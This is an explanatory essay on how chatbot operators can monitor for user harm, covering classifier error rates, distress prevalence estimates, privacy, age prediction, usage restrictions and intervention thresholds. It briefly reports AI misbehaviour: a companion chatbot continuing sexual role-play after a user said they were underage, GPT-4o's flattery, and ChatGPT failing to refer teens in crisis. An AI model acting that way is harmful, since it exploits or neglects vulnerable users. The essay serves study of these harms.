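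Reviewers therefore need software to sort the alarms first. Suppose a slower and more accurate model rechecks all 11,335, keeping 95% of the true ones and 5% of the false ones. Reviewers would then receive about 1,283 true alarms and 499 false ones, so 72% would be correct. But the two checks together would miss 217 of the 1,500 people, compared with 150 for the classifier alone. The calculation assumes that the second model does not repeat the first one's mistakes, though both models might well flag a short story about a suicide.

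In a random sample of 600 Ash sessions, clinicians who did not know the software's results found signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm in six. A language model used as a judge flagged all six and wrongly flagged five of the other 594. Slightly more than half of its alarms were right, partly because 1% of the sessions contained these signs, as one might expect of a mental health product. If the same judge made errors at the same rates where only 0.15% of sessions contained them, only about 15% of its alarms would be right. An operator that buys a classifier therefore cannot rely on the precision the seller measured on another product.

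### How many users are in distress

The 0.15% in this example is OpenAI's October 2025 estimate of the share of weekly ChatGPT users whose conversations include explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Platformer converted OpenAI's percentages into numbers of people, using the figure at the time of 800 million weekly users. The last column of the table does the same.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week, of 800 million |
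|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1,200,000 |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1,200,000 |

To make these estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to the signs of each problem, had outside mental health experts review its definitions, and measured how often the signs appeared in ChatGPT's traffic. The results are not diagnoses. Some people appear in more than one row, and the message figure for suicide includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts, which the user figure does not. The weekly shares also don't measure how many people are affected over a year. For a weekly share of 0.15%, the yearly share could range from 0.15%, if the same users are affected every week, to 7.8%, if different users are affected each week.

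False alarms make such estimates difficult too. An operator that simply counted the 11,335 alarms would conclude that 1.13% of its users were planning suicide, more than seven times the true share. It can correct for this if it knows how often its classifier is wrong. With *a* as the share of users flagged,

*p* = (*a* − *f*) / (*c* − *f*)

The correction is very sensitive to *f*. Suppose the true share is 0.15% and the operator believes that *f* is 1%. If *f* is really 0.9%, the corrected estimate is 0.04%, and if it is really 1.1%, the estimate is 0.26%. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change its numbers significantly, and that later figures may not be comparable with these. It did not publish its detectors' error rates with the estimates, so readers cannot calculate a margin of error. The figures are good evidence that the problem involves a very large number of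 people, but weak evidence that suicidal planning is, say, twice as common as psychosis or mania.

In May 2026, OpenAI called such conversations rare but gave no new percentages. If the 2025 percentages still applied to 1.2 billion weekly users, about 1.8 million people a week would show signs of suicidal planning.

### Following a conversation or an account

A classifier that reads whole conversations can use context that a single message lacks, such as the key to a private code, and can track how the conversation is changing. Weilnhammer and colleagues sorted their 810 simulated conversations by how the chatbot's behaviour changed from turn to turn. Some stayed safe, some worsened gradually, some worsened after the first turn and stayed bad, and some worsened and then recovered. A monitoring system that kept only the worst score from each conversation could not distinguish a recovery from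 a continuing decline, and one that checked only the last reply could miss what happened in the middle.

Some signs are spread over several conversations on the same account. OpenAI's safety summaries are meant for these cases. They are notes that carry safety facts from one ChatGPT conversation to the next. A model trained for the task writes them, and the company keeps them for a limited time. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower accuracy score is a concern because a mistaken note about a user's state of mind could affect how ChatGPT treats that person in later conversations.

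Akpinar and colleagues at Microsoft propose monitoring the chatbot's behaviour instead of the user's state. In four of their eight behaviours, the chatbot claims to be like a person, with consciousness, a life history, a body or emotions. In the other four, it says it needs the user's company, presents itself as better than human relationships, promises always to agree with the user, or helps the user invade someone else's privacy.

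To train their detectors, the researchers used a language model to write messages and scenarios designed to provoke these behaviours. They collected 47,062 replies from several chatbots, had a model label each reply three times for each behaviour, and kept the majority label. One person independently labelled 2,959 cases, and the model's labels matched that person's in 92.4% of them.

They then compared four kinds of detector. The simplest converts a reply into a list of 3,072 numbers that represent its meaning and applies a statistical formula to them. The second applies a small neural network to the same numbers. The third, which is the most expensive, uses a large language model to check every reply for every behaviour. The fourth is a cascade, in which the formula picks out any reply that might show a behaviour and the language model checks only those.

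| Detector | Precision | Recall | Reduction in calls to the language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | 76% | 74% | 100% |
| Small neural network | 80% | 71% | 100% |
| Language model | 80% | 78% | 0% |
| Cascade | 86% | 76% | 73% |

The cascade has the highest precision and nearly the highest recall, with about a quarter of the calls. In WildChat's ordinary conversations, where these behaviours are rarer, it reduced calls by 97%. Its precision in everyday use would probably be below 86%, however, because the test set was built to include many examples of the behaviours, and precision tends to fall as a behaviour gets rarer.

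The detectors' performance also varied with the data. On a small set of replies from the conversations of people who had suffered delusions, 97% of the cascade's detections were right, compared with 66% of the formula's. On excerpts from the companion chatbot Replika that users had posted on Reddit, the figures were about 76% and 38%. The language model flagged 27% of the Replika replies for claiming to have a body. Many of these were role-play, with stage directions such as a hug between asterisks, which the researchers had left out of the training data. They could not say whether the model was flagging real claims or taking fiction literally.

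In the delusion conversations, after a reply that encouraged attachment, another one was 7.3 times as likely as usual on the next turn. This supports counting detections across a conversation instead of reacting to each one. But the researchers warn that even a cluster of detections measures risk, not harm, and that nobody should use detections to judge particular users. Until research shows which patterns predict harm, the counts are more useful for comparing versions of a chatbot than for finding the people it has hurt.

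### Reading a sample

To find out what a classifier missed, someone has to read conversations it did not flag, preferably chosen at random.

Finding the cases a classifier misses takes a lot of reading. In the example with a million users, the classifier misses 150 people among the 988,665 it does not flag, or about one in 6,600. A reviewer who read the conversations of 1,000 unflagged users would probably find none of them, while reading those of 1,000 flagged users would turn up about 120 real cases. Reviewers can therefore measure a classifier's precision in a few days, but measuring its recall on a rare problem may take months.

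Stamatis and colleagues saved time by using a language model judge, separate from Ash's classifier, to choose which sessions clinicians would read. They ran the judge four times on each of 20,000 random Ash sessions from September and December 2025, and it flagged 800. Ash's classifier had detected 456 of these, so clinicians read the other 344 and confirmed signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm in 80. Even if all 456 of its detections were correct, the classifier had caught at most 85% of the real cases among the flagged sessions.

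Ash's main model did better than its classifier. It gave crisis resources in 77 of the 80 sessions that the classifier missed. The other three involved self-harm, not suicide, and in one of them the user wrote only the ambiguous abbreviation "SH". The model also responded properly in all six cases that clinicians found in the random sample of 600, but a chatbot that failed 39% of such users would still have about a 5% chance of getting all six right. The study puts the upper bound on failures at 0.5% of all sessions, which is less reassuring because only about 1% of sessions contained these signs. Four of the six authors work for the company that makes Ash, although publishing the classifier's misses counts in their favour.

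Reading conversations is also the best way to find problems that nobody has thought to count. *MATRI* (Jha, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a weekly review of a WhatsApp chatbot that answers questions about pregnancy and newborn babies in India. Reviewers first remove duplicates, greetings and acknowledgements. They then note each remaining message's topic and whether it is a full question, a fragment or a reply to a question from the chatbot. Next, they look for missed emergencies, unnecessary warnings, calculation errors, forgotten context, failures to find the right medical guidance, and slow replies. Finally, they record recurring patterns with examples and recommend changes.

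The team uses the review to find faults and does not calculate a safety rate from it, which is sensible because the procedure changed as reviewers learned what to look for, and clinicians did not confirm the risk labels. In tests before launch, MATRI missed 31 of 270 cases that needed care and raised a false alarm in 24 of 180 that did not. About 91% of its warnings were right, but 60% of the test cases needed care. If only 1% of real messages did, the same error rates would mean that about 6% of warnings were right, and mothers would soon learn to ignore them.

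A small operator could combine human review with automatic checks, as Google did with a chatbot that interviews possible scam victims on its payment app in India (Jaipuria, Gatto and colleagues, *CASE*, 2025). During a gradual launch, people reviewed a high proportion of the conversations, which gave the team a baseline. An automatic rater then assessed every conversation, while people read only a sample. The team compared the two sets of ratings to correct the rater and to spot new problems. The team found no severe violations in about 3,600 conversations after launch, but by the rule for clean tests, the true rate could still be as high as 83 in 100,000.

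### Complaints and incident reports

Users can report things that the operator's software would never detect, including what happened after they closed the app. A user's screenshots led NEDA to take Tessa offline, and users noticed GPT-4o's flattery within days of the update. But people complain only about what they notice and dislike. A user who believes ChatGPT has revealed a secret mission to them may be delighted with it, and a pupil who has come to depend on the homework helper is unlikely to report a bad answer.

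The quality of complaints also depends on how the operator collects them. Jaipuria and colleagues argue that forms and text boxes produce vague reports because they don't allow follow-up questions. In more than 45% of sessions with Google's interviewing chatbot, users answered at least three such questions. A second model turned each interview into structured data. Its labels matched those of human reviewers 84% of the time on whether the person had been scammed and 75% of the time on the type of scam. An operator could use the same approach for complaints about a chatbot but should keep users' original words, since the structured version will sometimes be wrong.

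Some complaints become incident reports, which are records of serious events that companies keep for themselves or send to a regulator. In *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) warn against using such records to compare how safe systems are. Their example is self-driving cars. US regulators require companies to report certain crashes, but the reports may be incomplete, and several may describe the same crash. The reports also leave out miles driven, so a company may have more crashes simply because it has more cars on the road.

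Lin and colleagues intend the argument to apply to any AI system in use, and it suits chatbots well. The number of reports depends on how many people are exposed to a product, how often it harms them, and how many of those harms anyone reports:

reports = exposure × harm rate × share reported

Suppose one chatbot has 40 reports from 20 million users and another has 12 from one million. The smaller chatbot has six times as many reports per user. But if its users spend two hours a day on it and the larger chatbot's users spend two minutes, it has only a tenth as many reports per hour of use. Both comparisons are valid, but a regulator that received only the report counts could make neither. It would also have to guess what share of incidents are reported. That share is probably much lower for chatbots than for cars, because a crash is hard to miss, while a family may never find out that a chatbot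 was involved in a death.

### Following users over time

Finding out whether a chatbot is harming people eventually requires asking them how they are. The MATRI team randomly assigned about 30,000 people to either the new assistant or an older system. Those with the new assistant sent 1.57 times as many messages in two weeks, but the researchers caution that this does not show that anybody became healthier or better informed. More messages to a companion chatbot would be even harder to interpret, because users could be finding it helpful or could have become dependent on it.

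Researchers can fill this gap by combining conversations with questionnaires. *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (2026) linked participants' ChatGPT histories to their scores on a standard depression questionnaire. People who scored 10 or higher, a common threshold for moderate depression, had 5.7% of their conversations about mental health, compared with 3.1% for everyone else. The difference is real but small, so an operator that tried to identify depressed users by the topics they discuss would miss many of them and wrongly flag many other users.

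Such a study still cannot show whether the chatbot made anyone depressed, since depressed people may also turn to chatbots more often. An experiment can, if it randomly assigns people to use a chatbot in different ways and follows them for weeks or months. But an experiment needs many people to detect a rare harm. To detect a doubling from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000, it would need about 24,000 people in each group, according to the formula for comparing two versions of a product. Loneliness is common enough to study this way, but suicide attempts are usually too rare.

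The results also take time, and the company has to act on them. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, a study by MIT and OpenAI reported troubling findings about heavy users in March 2025. Safety researchers proposed reminding people to take a break during very long sessions. Some people at OpenAI thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough, and the company adopted the idea only months later, after reports of severe effects on some users. The criticism may have been fair, but a reminder to take a break is such a small measure that weak evidence should have been enough.

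### The cost to privacy

Many users probably still share Jason Rohrer's view that a conversation with a chatbot is private. In September 2026, *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) reported from leaked documents that people were reading ChatGPT users' prompts, some of which contained sensitive personal information. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) adds that the European Union's top court has made the company that collects the data responsible for informing users. The prompts were read to improve OpenAI's models, not to protect users, but the purpose may not matter to a person whose confession a stranger has read.

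False alarms make the objection stronger. If reviewers read every flagged conversation in the example with a million users, they would read the private messages of 9,985 people who were not planning suicide. Some would be grieving or asking on behalf of a friend. Users who expect this may stop confiding in the chatbot or move to one that nobody monitors, and then the operator would learn nothing about them.

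One way to protect users' privacy is to run a classifier on their own devices that sends out only an alarm or a count. This works well if the chatbot also runs on the device. The homework helper's messages go to the operator's server anyway, so a local classifier would add little protection. The operator can get most of the benefit by having software on the server check every conversation without any person reading it.

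Operators can also monitor conversations in aggregate. Software can write a short description of each conversation that omits names, group similar descriptions, and show staff only the groups above a minimum size. Staff might learn that many pupils ask for help with anxiety before exams, which no list of prohibited content would have revealed. But if the minimum is 50 pupils, staff never see a problem that affects only ten. They also cannot tell from the groups which pupil needs help.

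Deleting data quickly limits what a thief or a curious employee could find, but it also removes the history needed to notice a slow change. An operator that deletes everything after 30 days cannot discover in June that a pupil has been withdrawing from friends since January. Keeping only brief notes or scores for longer, as OpenAI does with its safety summaries, is a reasonable compromise if the notes are accurate.

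The operator can also limit how much of users' conversations its staff see. Akpinar and colleagues suggest applying detectors only to the chatbot's replies, encrypting the results, restricting access to them, and testing the detectors on artificial or public conversations so that staff need not routinely read users' messages. Checking only the replies reduces the exposure of users' messages but doesn't eliminate it, because replies often repeat what the user said. Testing on other data also has a drawback, since in their own work with Replika the detectors were much less precise on a kind of conversation they had not been trained on. An operator seems to need to read some real conversations to know whether its monitoring works.

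For the homework helper, that amount of reading can be small. If its classifier misses ten of the 200 pupils a month who show signs of suicidal thoughts, and wrongly flags 1% of the other 199,800, it will produce about 190 true alarms and 1,998 false ones. A second check like the one described earlier would reduce these to about 180 true alarms and 100 false ones. One trained person could read those 280 conversations a month and a small random sample with the names removed. The operator could tell pupils and parents in plain language that a person reads some conversations.

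### What outsiders cannot check

People outside the company can test a chatbot by posing as users. For the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, published in October 2026, testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to parent accounts. None of the parent accounts received an alert. If alerts worked for 22% of such accounts, a dozen independent tests would all produce no alert only about 5% of the time. This is strong evidence of a fault on new accounts, but it cannot show how many real parents missed an alert or whether ChatGPT treats accounts with months of history differently.

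Outsiders can learn more when companies cooperate. The research organisation Transluce published an evaluation in August 2026 that simulated more than 50,000 conversations between 77 versions of AI systems and users in a mental health crisis. OpenAI and Anthropic made the simulations more realistic by giving Transluce anonymised information about how real people seek mental health support from their chatbots. Those two companies and Google DeepMind also gave Transluce special access to study how their consumer apps differ from the APIs that most outsiders test. The evaluation found that newer models respond much better to an obvious crisis but still sometimes struggle with stories and role-play about suicide. It did not measure how often real users get a bad reply.

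Only the company has the conversations, the number of users and the errors its classifiers make, so outsiders cannot recalculate OpenAI's estimates that 0.15% of its users show signs of suicidal planning or that an update reduced bad replies by 65%. They also cannot tell whether reported incidents fell because fewer people came to harm or because the company raised a threshold. Companies are starting to publish more, but they choose what to count in their own reports. According to *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026), OpenAI released its first report on teenagers' use in October 2026.

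Lin and colleagues describe the same difficulty with self-driving cars. The operator has the best data but also an interest in the result, so independent checks are important even if its analysis is right. Researchers can partly avoid relying on the company by asking users to share their own histories, as the depression study did, but volunteers may differ from other users. Without releasing any conversations, a company could make its figures much easier to check by publishing its definitions, its classifiers' error rates, the number of users and conversations it examined, and the dates on which it changed any of these. It could then let independent researchers rerun the count on its own computers and take away only the totals.

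## Restrictions on who may use a chatbot, for what and for how long

Monitoring helps a pupil in danger only if a person or a classifier detects the danger. A restriction applies to everyone it covers, whether or not any danger has been detected. If the homework helper closes at ten in the evening, the ten pupils a month whose warning signs the classifier misses can't use it after that, but neither can the 199,800 who showed no such signs, some of whom have an essay due in the morning.

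### What an operator can limit

| Limit on | Example | Harm it should reduce | How it works | Way round it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users | Only adults may use a companion chatbot | Harm to people who are especially vulnerable | The operator checks age or credentials | A false birthdate or a borrowed account |
| Purposes and topics | The homework helper discusses only school subjects | Bad advice on matters the operator has not prepared for | Instructions and filters turn other requests away | Presenting the request as fiction or an essay question |
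| Length and frequency | Five exchanges per conversation, or two hours a day | Safeguards that weaken in long conversations, and dependence | Software counts exchanges or minutes | A new conversation, a second account or another chatbot |
| Features | No memory, notifications or romantic role-play | Unhealthy attachment | The operator switches the feature off | Pasting in old conversations, or role-play by hints |
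| Size of release | 1,000 invited users | Harm from faults nobody has found yet | Fewer people use the product while the operator looks for faults | Invited users share their accounts |

Some restrictions on features take almost nothing away from users. Character.AI, a platform with more than ten million chatbot characters made by its users, sent people emails from new characters to draw them into more conversations, according to *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of young people on the platform. An operator can stop such emails without changing any conversations, and few users would try to get around the restriction.

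Restrictions on topics are harder to enforce because the model has to recognise the topic and keep to the rule. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers who rely too much on companion chatbots, one user described telling a chatbot during role-play that they were underage. The chatbot went on using sexual language, even though the user was asking it to respect a restriction rather than trying to evade one.

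People can pass a credential check by using someone else's credentials. For example, a health chatbot that gives drug doses only to verified doctors can check a licence number, but not whether the user is the doctor it belongs to.

A small release, such as the private beta in which OpenAI first offered GPT-3, limits the damage from an unknown fault but also makes the fault harder to find. If a fault seriously harms one user in 10,000 each month, a release to 1,000 people has about a 90% chance of harming nobody in its first month (0.9999<sup>1,000</sup> ≈ 0.90). The operator may take a month without serious harm as a good sign and open the product to a million people, in which case the fault would harm about 100 of them every month.

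### Bing's limit on turns

In February 2023 Microsoft was testing a chatbot in its Bing search engine with selected users, who reported strange replies, especially in long conversations. On 17 February the company limited these users to 5 turns per session and 50 per day, as Neowin's *Bing Chat now has some hard daily and session turn limits* reported. A turn is one question and one reply. Microsoft said that long sessions confused the model.

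Microsoft argued that most people found what they wanted within five turns and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages, according to Tom's Guide's *Bing with ChatGPT is getting limited to just 5 questions per session*. The 1% figure doesn't show how many conversations the five-turn cap cut short, because five turns make only ten messages and the cap also ended many conversations much shorter than 50 messages.

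Microsoft began relaxing the cap five days later, raising the limits to 6 turns per session and 60 per day, according to Search Engine Land's *Bing limits chat sessions*. It raised the daily limit to 100 on 24 February, and the two limits to 10 and 120 on 8 March. Pureinfotech's *Microsoft ups Bing AI chats per session and day limits* (2023) records a further rise to 15 and 150, and then to 20 and 200 by 25 March. Both limits had quadrupled in five weeks. Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft executive, attributed the March increase to "steady progress with quality of experience" in a post that Digital Trends (2023) reproduced. He did not say how often the chatbot gave strange replies at five turns or at ten, so outsiders could not tell whether the model had improved or Microsoft had become more tolerant of its faults.

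*Microsoft’s Bing AI Chatbot Is Now Limited To 50 Turns Per Day* describes how the chatbot asked the user to press "New topic" when a session reached its limit. A tester could press it and carry on, up to ten full sessions a day. This hardly weakened the cap against the harm Microsoft was worried about, because that harm came from the accumulated text of the conversation, which a new topic cleared. The same cap would do little about dependence, since a lonely user could start again. It would also work less well in a product that remembers earlier conversations.

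### OpenAI's limit on output

OpenAI limited the length of each GPT-3 output to hinder disinformation. In earlier influence operations, people had written long misleading articles by hand, and OpenAI feared that GPT-3 would write them faster. Anyone determined to produce an article could presumably still ask for it one paragraph at a time.

OpenAI ran a pilot with a small number of customers to see whether it could safely allow longer texts, and found that the limits on length made little difference to violations. It came to believe that short posts, which such limits do not prevent, might be the greater risk because they could amplify misleading content or draw people to it.

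The pilot is weaker evidence than it sounds, because customers who work closely with OpenAI on a trial are unlikely to be running an influence operation and might have broken few rules whatever length they were allowed. Still, the restriction made every honest developer's product worse, and OpenAI had based it on how propagandists worked before they had language models. Microsoft at least limited Bing's conversations after seeing them go wrong.

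### Character.AI's ban for under-18s

On 29 October 2025, Character.AI announced that by 25 November it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots* (2025) attributes the decision to pressure from lawmakers and a series of lawsuits over harm to children. One suit concerned a 14-year-old boy who killed himself after forming an intense attachment to a character. The company told Fortune (2025) that it wanted to set a precedent that puts teenagers' safety first.

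Until the ban took effect, minors could chat on Character.AI for up to two hours a day. Its co-founder Noam Shazeer had said that users averaged about two hours a day. If teenagers were typical users, the interim limit would not have affected many of them, though it would have restricted those who reportedly used the platform for seven hours a day.

Newser's *Chatbot's 'Very, Very Bold' Move* (2025) reports that the company deployed its own model, which estimates age from users' interactions and other data, to find minors who had given a false age. The company does not appear to have published how many users lost access or how many minors the model missed. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) summarises the most detailed criticism, which a group of US state attorneys general made in a court filing in October 2026. They say that the ban reaches only users whom the company correctly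 identifies as minors, that minors can get round it, and that it does not cover a feature called Stories.

The filing also cites company records showing more than 21.6 million US accounts by March 2025, about a tenth of them with a declared age under 18. The attorneys general believe that many other accounts belonged to minors who had claimed to be adults. These are allegations from officials who had been investigating the company, and the officials don't say how many minors still chat. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* also says it is easy to sign up with a false age, but its evidence that young people still get in is anecdotal.

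Even less is known about whether the ban made anyone safer. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compiled 30 changes to companion chatbots, including Character.AI's time limit and its ban, and analysed Reddit posts around 19 such events. Expressions of anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal thoughts rose immediately after the changes. But the study pooled many events, followed each for only 14 days, and measured what people posted rather than what happened to them. It also left out most changes that had not visibly upset users, which probably makes the average reaction look worse. A benefit such as better sleep or more time with friends might take months to appear and would seldom prompt a post.

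Character.AI's ban on open-ended chats for minors may not last. The company filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 and told users in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) that it would close the platform if no buyer came forward. The attorneys general point out that the ban is voluntary and that a buyer could reverse it, so they want any sale to include restrictions on minors' use of such chats.

### Estimating age from behaviour

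Asking users for their birthdate identifies only the minors who answer truthfully. Identity documents are more reliable, but the operator would have to collect them from every adult. Age prediction is a compromise in which software estimates each user's age and the operator requests proof only from users who dispute the estimate.

A developer can train an age-prediction model on accounts whose owners' ages are known, so that it learns which patterns of use are typical of young people. OpenAI's model for ChatGPT uses the age of the account, when the person is active, how they use the product, what they talk about, and their stated age. From such data, a model can estimate the probability that a user is under 18, and the operator decides how high that probability must be before the restrictions apply.

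The model can leave a minor in the adult version or put an adult in the version for minors. Let *M* be the cost of the first error and *A* the cost of the second. The operator does least harm on average by restricting the account when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*A*, that is, when

*p* > *A* / (*A* + *M*)

If missing a minor is four times as bad as restricting an adult, the operator should restrict anyone with more than a 20% chance of being under 18. Many of the people restricted will be adults. Suppose that 50,000 of a million accounts registered to adults really belong to minors, and that the model identifies 80% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the adults. The operator would then restrict 40,000 minors and 47,500 adults, and 10,000 minors would still have the adult version.

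The right threshold also depends on what the restricted user loses. According to AI News, an adult wrongly classed as a minor in ChatGPT can prove their age by sending a selfie to Persona, an identity-checking company. For most people, the inconvenience and loss of privacy are small. An adult shut out of a companion chatbot they have talked to for three years would lose much more, so a threshold of 20% might be too low in that case.

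### ChatGPT's controls in late 2026

OpenAI began using age prediction in January 2026. It restricted graphic violence, dangerous viral challenges, extreme dieting, and sexual, romantic or violent role-play for users it predicted to be minors (Pulse Nigeria, 2026). Since 18 August, ChatGPT has placed anyone it estimates to be under 18, or who gives an age from 13 to 17, in a teen version (OpenAI, *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, 2026). This version uses the same app with different settings, instructions and classifiers. It reminds teenagers to take breaks and is meant to avoid using romantic language or implying that it has feelings. The announcement gives no error rate for the age estimates.

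The Youth AI Safety Institute tried more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch. Its adult-registered test accounts never switched to the teen version over many days of testing, even when testers said they were 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it. This suggests that telling ChatGPT one's age in conversation is not enough to trigger the switch. The test does not show how often the model misses real 13-year-olds, because adults pretending to be children may still behave like adults in every other way the model can measure. ChatGPT kept refusing explicit sexual role-play in the tests, but it responded less well to teenagers in crisis, failing to refer them to help in more than a quarter of the cases that called for it.

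Parents who link their account to a teenager's can set Quiet Hours, when ChatGPT is unavailable, and Study Hours, when new chats start in a mode that gives hints instead of answers. The institute's testers left this mode by deleting "@study" from the message box. Safety alerts never arrived for the testers' new accounts but did for accounts with weeks of conversations on sensitive topics, so they would be little help to a parent whose child has a first crisis on a new account.

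Meta took a blunter approach by announcing controls that let parents block their children from chatting with its AI characters altogether.

Such controls rely on parents knowing what to control. *What Parents Can See* (2026), which compared Reddit posts by parents and teenagers, found that parents notice late-night use but tend to miss conversations in which a teenager seeks emotional support. Teenagers mentioned emotional support more often than any other use. Quiet Hours therefore address a problem that many parents could already see, and teenagers can still confide in ChatGPT during the rest of the day.

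### What experiments have found

Some laws now require time limits or break reminders for chatbot users, but no published trial appears to have randomly assigned users to either one and measured how they fared. The closest evidence comes from trials of other things.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) reports a four-week trial by MIT and OpenAI that preceded the proposal for break reminders in ChatGPT. The trial randomly assigned how people communicated with the chatbot and what they talked about, but participants chose how long to use it. Heavier users ended up more emotionally dependent, but because use was not assigned, dependence may have led to longer use instead of the reverse. Everyone in the trial had a chatbot, so it also can't show how people would have done without one.

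*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises another trial, which did include such a group. The trial assigned 183 people either to chat with an AI companion or to play word games every day for three weeks. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, and four weeks later the word games had proved more habit-forming. With about 90 people in each group, the trial could reliably detect only differences of at least about 0.4 standard deviations, twice the size of Tessa's effect on worries about weight and shape. The results are a reason to doubt that a time limit would do much for the average user, but they provide little evidence about a teenager who chats for seven hours a day.

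The evidence on warmth is much better. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 2,028 British adults talked to a language model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal calculations to make it more or less inclined to seek a relationship with the user, on a scale from −1 to +1, where 0 is its normal behaviour. They also varied the topic and whether the model remembered earlier conversations.

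People with the warmer models reported more sadness when conversations ended, by about 6 points out of 100. For every 23 people given a warm model instead of a cold one, about one additional person came to want the model more while liking it less, which the researchers regard as a sign of dependency. The figure was one in 11 for a warm model that discussed personal and emotional matters, compared with a cold model that discussed politics. Warmth had no measurable effect on emotional or social health. Switching off the models' memory made little difference to most results, which is discouraging for operators who hope to reduce attachment that way.

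Attachment peaked at a warmth of about +0.5 and was lower at +1, probably because people found the warmest model off-putting. An operator that toned down an extremely affectionate chatbot could therefore make its users more attached. Toning down the typical 2025 model, which the researchers put at about +0.3, should reduce attachment. These results come from short daily conversations with adults from the general population and may not hold for teenagers or people in distress.

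Operators have a commercial reason to give their chatbots a warm tone. In *AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 9,586 new users of the chatbot platform Agnes AI to a warm or a neutral persona on the same model. The warm persona increased exchanges by 24.2% over 18 days. Among people whose first message was social, it increased later sessions by 49.4%. Among people who arrived with a task, it made no significant difference in the first session. The experiment measured use, not harm, but it suggests that companion chatbots would lose far more business than homework helpers by adopting a neutral tone.

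### What restrictions cost

Adults can fairly complain that restrictions meant for children stop them from doing things they may lawfully do. Age prediction only partly solves this, because in the example above 47,500 adults would have to either prove their age with a selfie or use a chatbot for teenagers. An operator can do better by restricting a feature by default and letting adults switch it on. This does not protect a vulnerable adult who switches on romantic role-play, but the operator should overrule that choice only if it has evidence from actual use that the feature harms people like them. Without such evidence, Jason Rohrer's argument about consenting adults is hard to answer.

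Restrictions may deprive isolated people of help they cannot get elsewhere. One user in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* wrote that many teenagers use companion apps for comfort, creativity and "getting through hard moments", and not mainly for sexual content. Defenders of a ban could cite Kirk and colleagues, who found no benefit to wellbeing from a month of warm conversation, but that result was an average over the general population, and the sample did not include isolated teenagers. A narrower restriction would answer the objection better. Some users in the first study preferred sensible limits for younger people and a block on sexual material to a complete ban. For users who would lose access anyway, they stressed the need for time to adjust and for alternatives.

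The objection that seems hardest to answer is that users will move to less careful products. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It’s Time for Accountability* (2026), which argues for legal duties on chatbot companies, warns that teenagers may choose chatbots with fewer safeguards, often without their parents' knowledge. Suppose a ban is fully effective on one product, a share *m* of the banned users move to another, and the other product is *k* times as dangerous. The ban reduces harm only if

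*m* × *k* < 1

If a quarter of the banned users move to a chatbot *m* times as dangerous and the rest stop using chatbots, harm falls by a quarter when *m* is 3 and rises by a quarter when *m* is 5. Nobody seems to have measured *m* for Character.AI's teenagers, so it is uncertain whether the ban reduces or increases harm.

A rule that covers the whole market leaves users fewer alternatives than one operator's restriction does. *When AI Companions Disappear* (2026) reports that after China's rules on companion services took effect on 15 July 2026, some services continued with restrictions, while others had closed. But such a rule is hard to enforce on a model that someone runs on their own computer. An operator that sets its own restrictions can at least ask its users what they do instead. If pupils say they switch to a general chatbot that writes the whole essay when their homework helper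 closes at ten in the evening, the helper should probably stay open and keep giving hints.

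## Intervening when something goes wrong

Once the homework helper is in use, monitoring will sometimes reveal a pupil in danger or a fault in the product, and somebody must then decide what to do. An intervention based on a false alarm can hurt the person it was meant to protect, so more forceful interventions need better evidence.

### From a changed reply to withdrawal

| Intervention | Evidence that should trigger it | Cost of a mistake |
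|---|---|---|
| Changing the reply | A draft reply that a classifier scores as risky | A stilted or useless answer |
| Showing crisis help | Any plausible sign of danger, even a weak one | Annoyance, and users who learn to ignore the message |
| Routing to a more careful model | Distress, or a subject the usual model handles badly | Slower replies and an unexplained change of tone |
| Pausing the conversation | Replies that are getting worse, or a user who keeps asking for harmful material | A distressed person feels rejected |
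| Alerting a parent or chosen contact | Signs of acute danger, read in context | Lost trust, or trouble at home |
| Human review | An alarm that software cannot settle | A stranger reads a private conversation |
| Suspending the account | Serious misuse that a reviewer has confirmed | The user loses their work and history, and the operator loses sight of the user |
| Telling emergency services or police | A credible danger to someone's life | A frightening and occasionally dangerous visit |
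| Disabling a feature | Similar harm to several users, traced to the feature | Everyone else loses the feature too |
| Rollback | A new version that does worse than the old one | The old version's faults return |
| Withdrawal | Serious harm that the operator cannot reduce in any other way | Users lose help or company they relied on |

An operator will not always take these steps in order. A person should usually review an alarm before the operator alerts a parent, because more than a third of the helper's alarms would be false even after a second automatic check. A threat to kill someone tonight may justify calling the police at once.

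How sure the operator needs to be depends on what the intervention can achieve as well as what it costs. Let *p* be the probability that the user is really in danger, *L* the harm they face, *e* the share of that harm the intervention would prevent, and *C* the harm it does to someone who was never in danger. Acting does more good than harm on average when *peL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, that is, when

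*p* > *C* / (*C* + *eL*)

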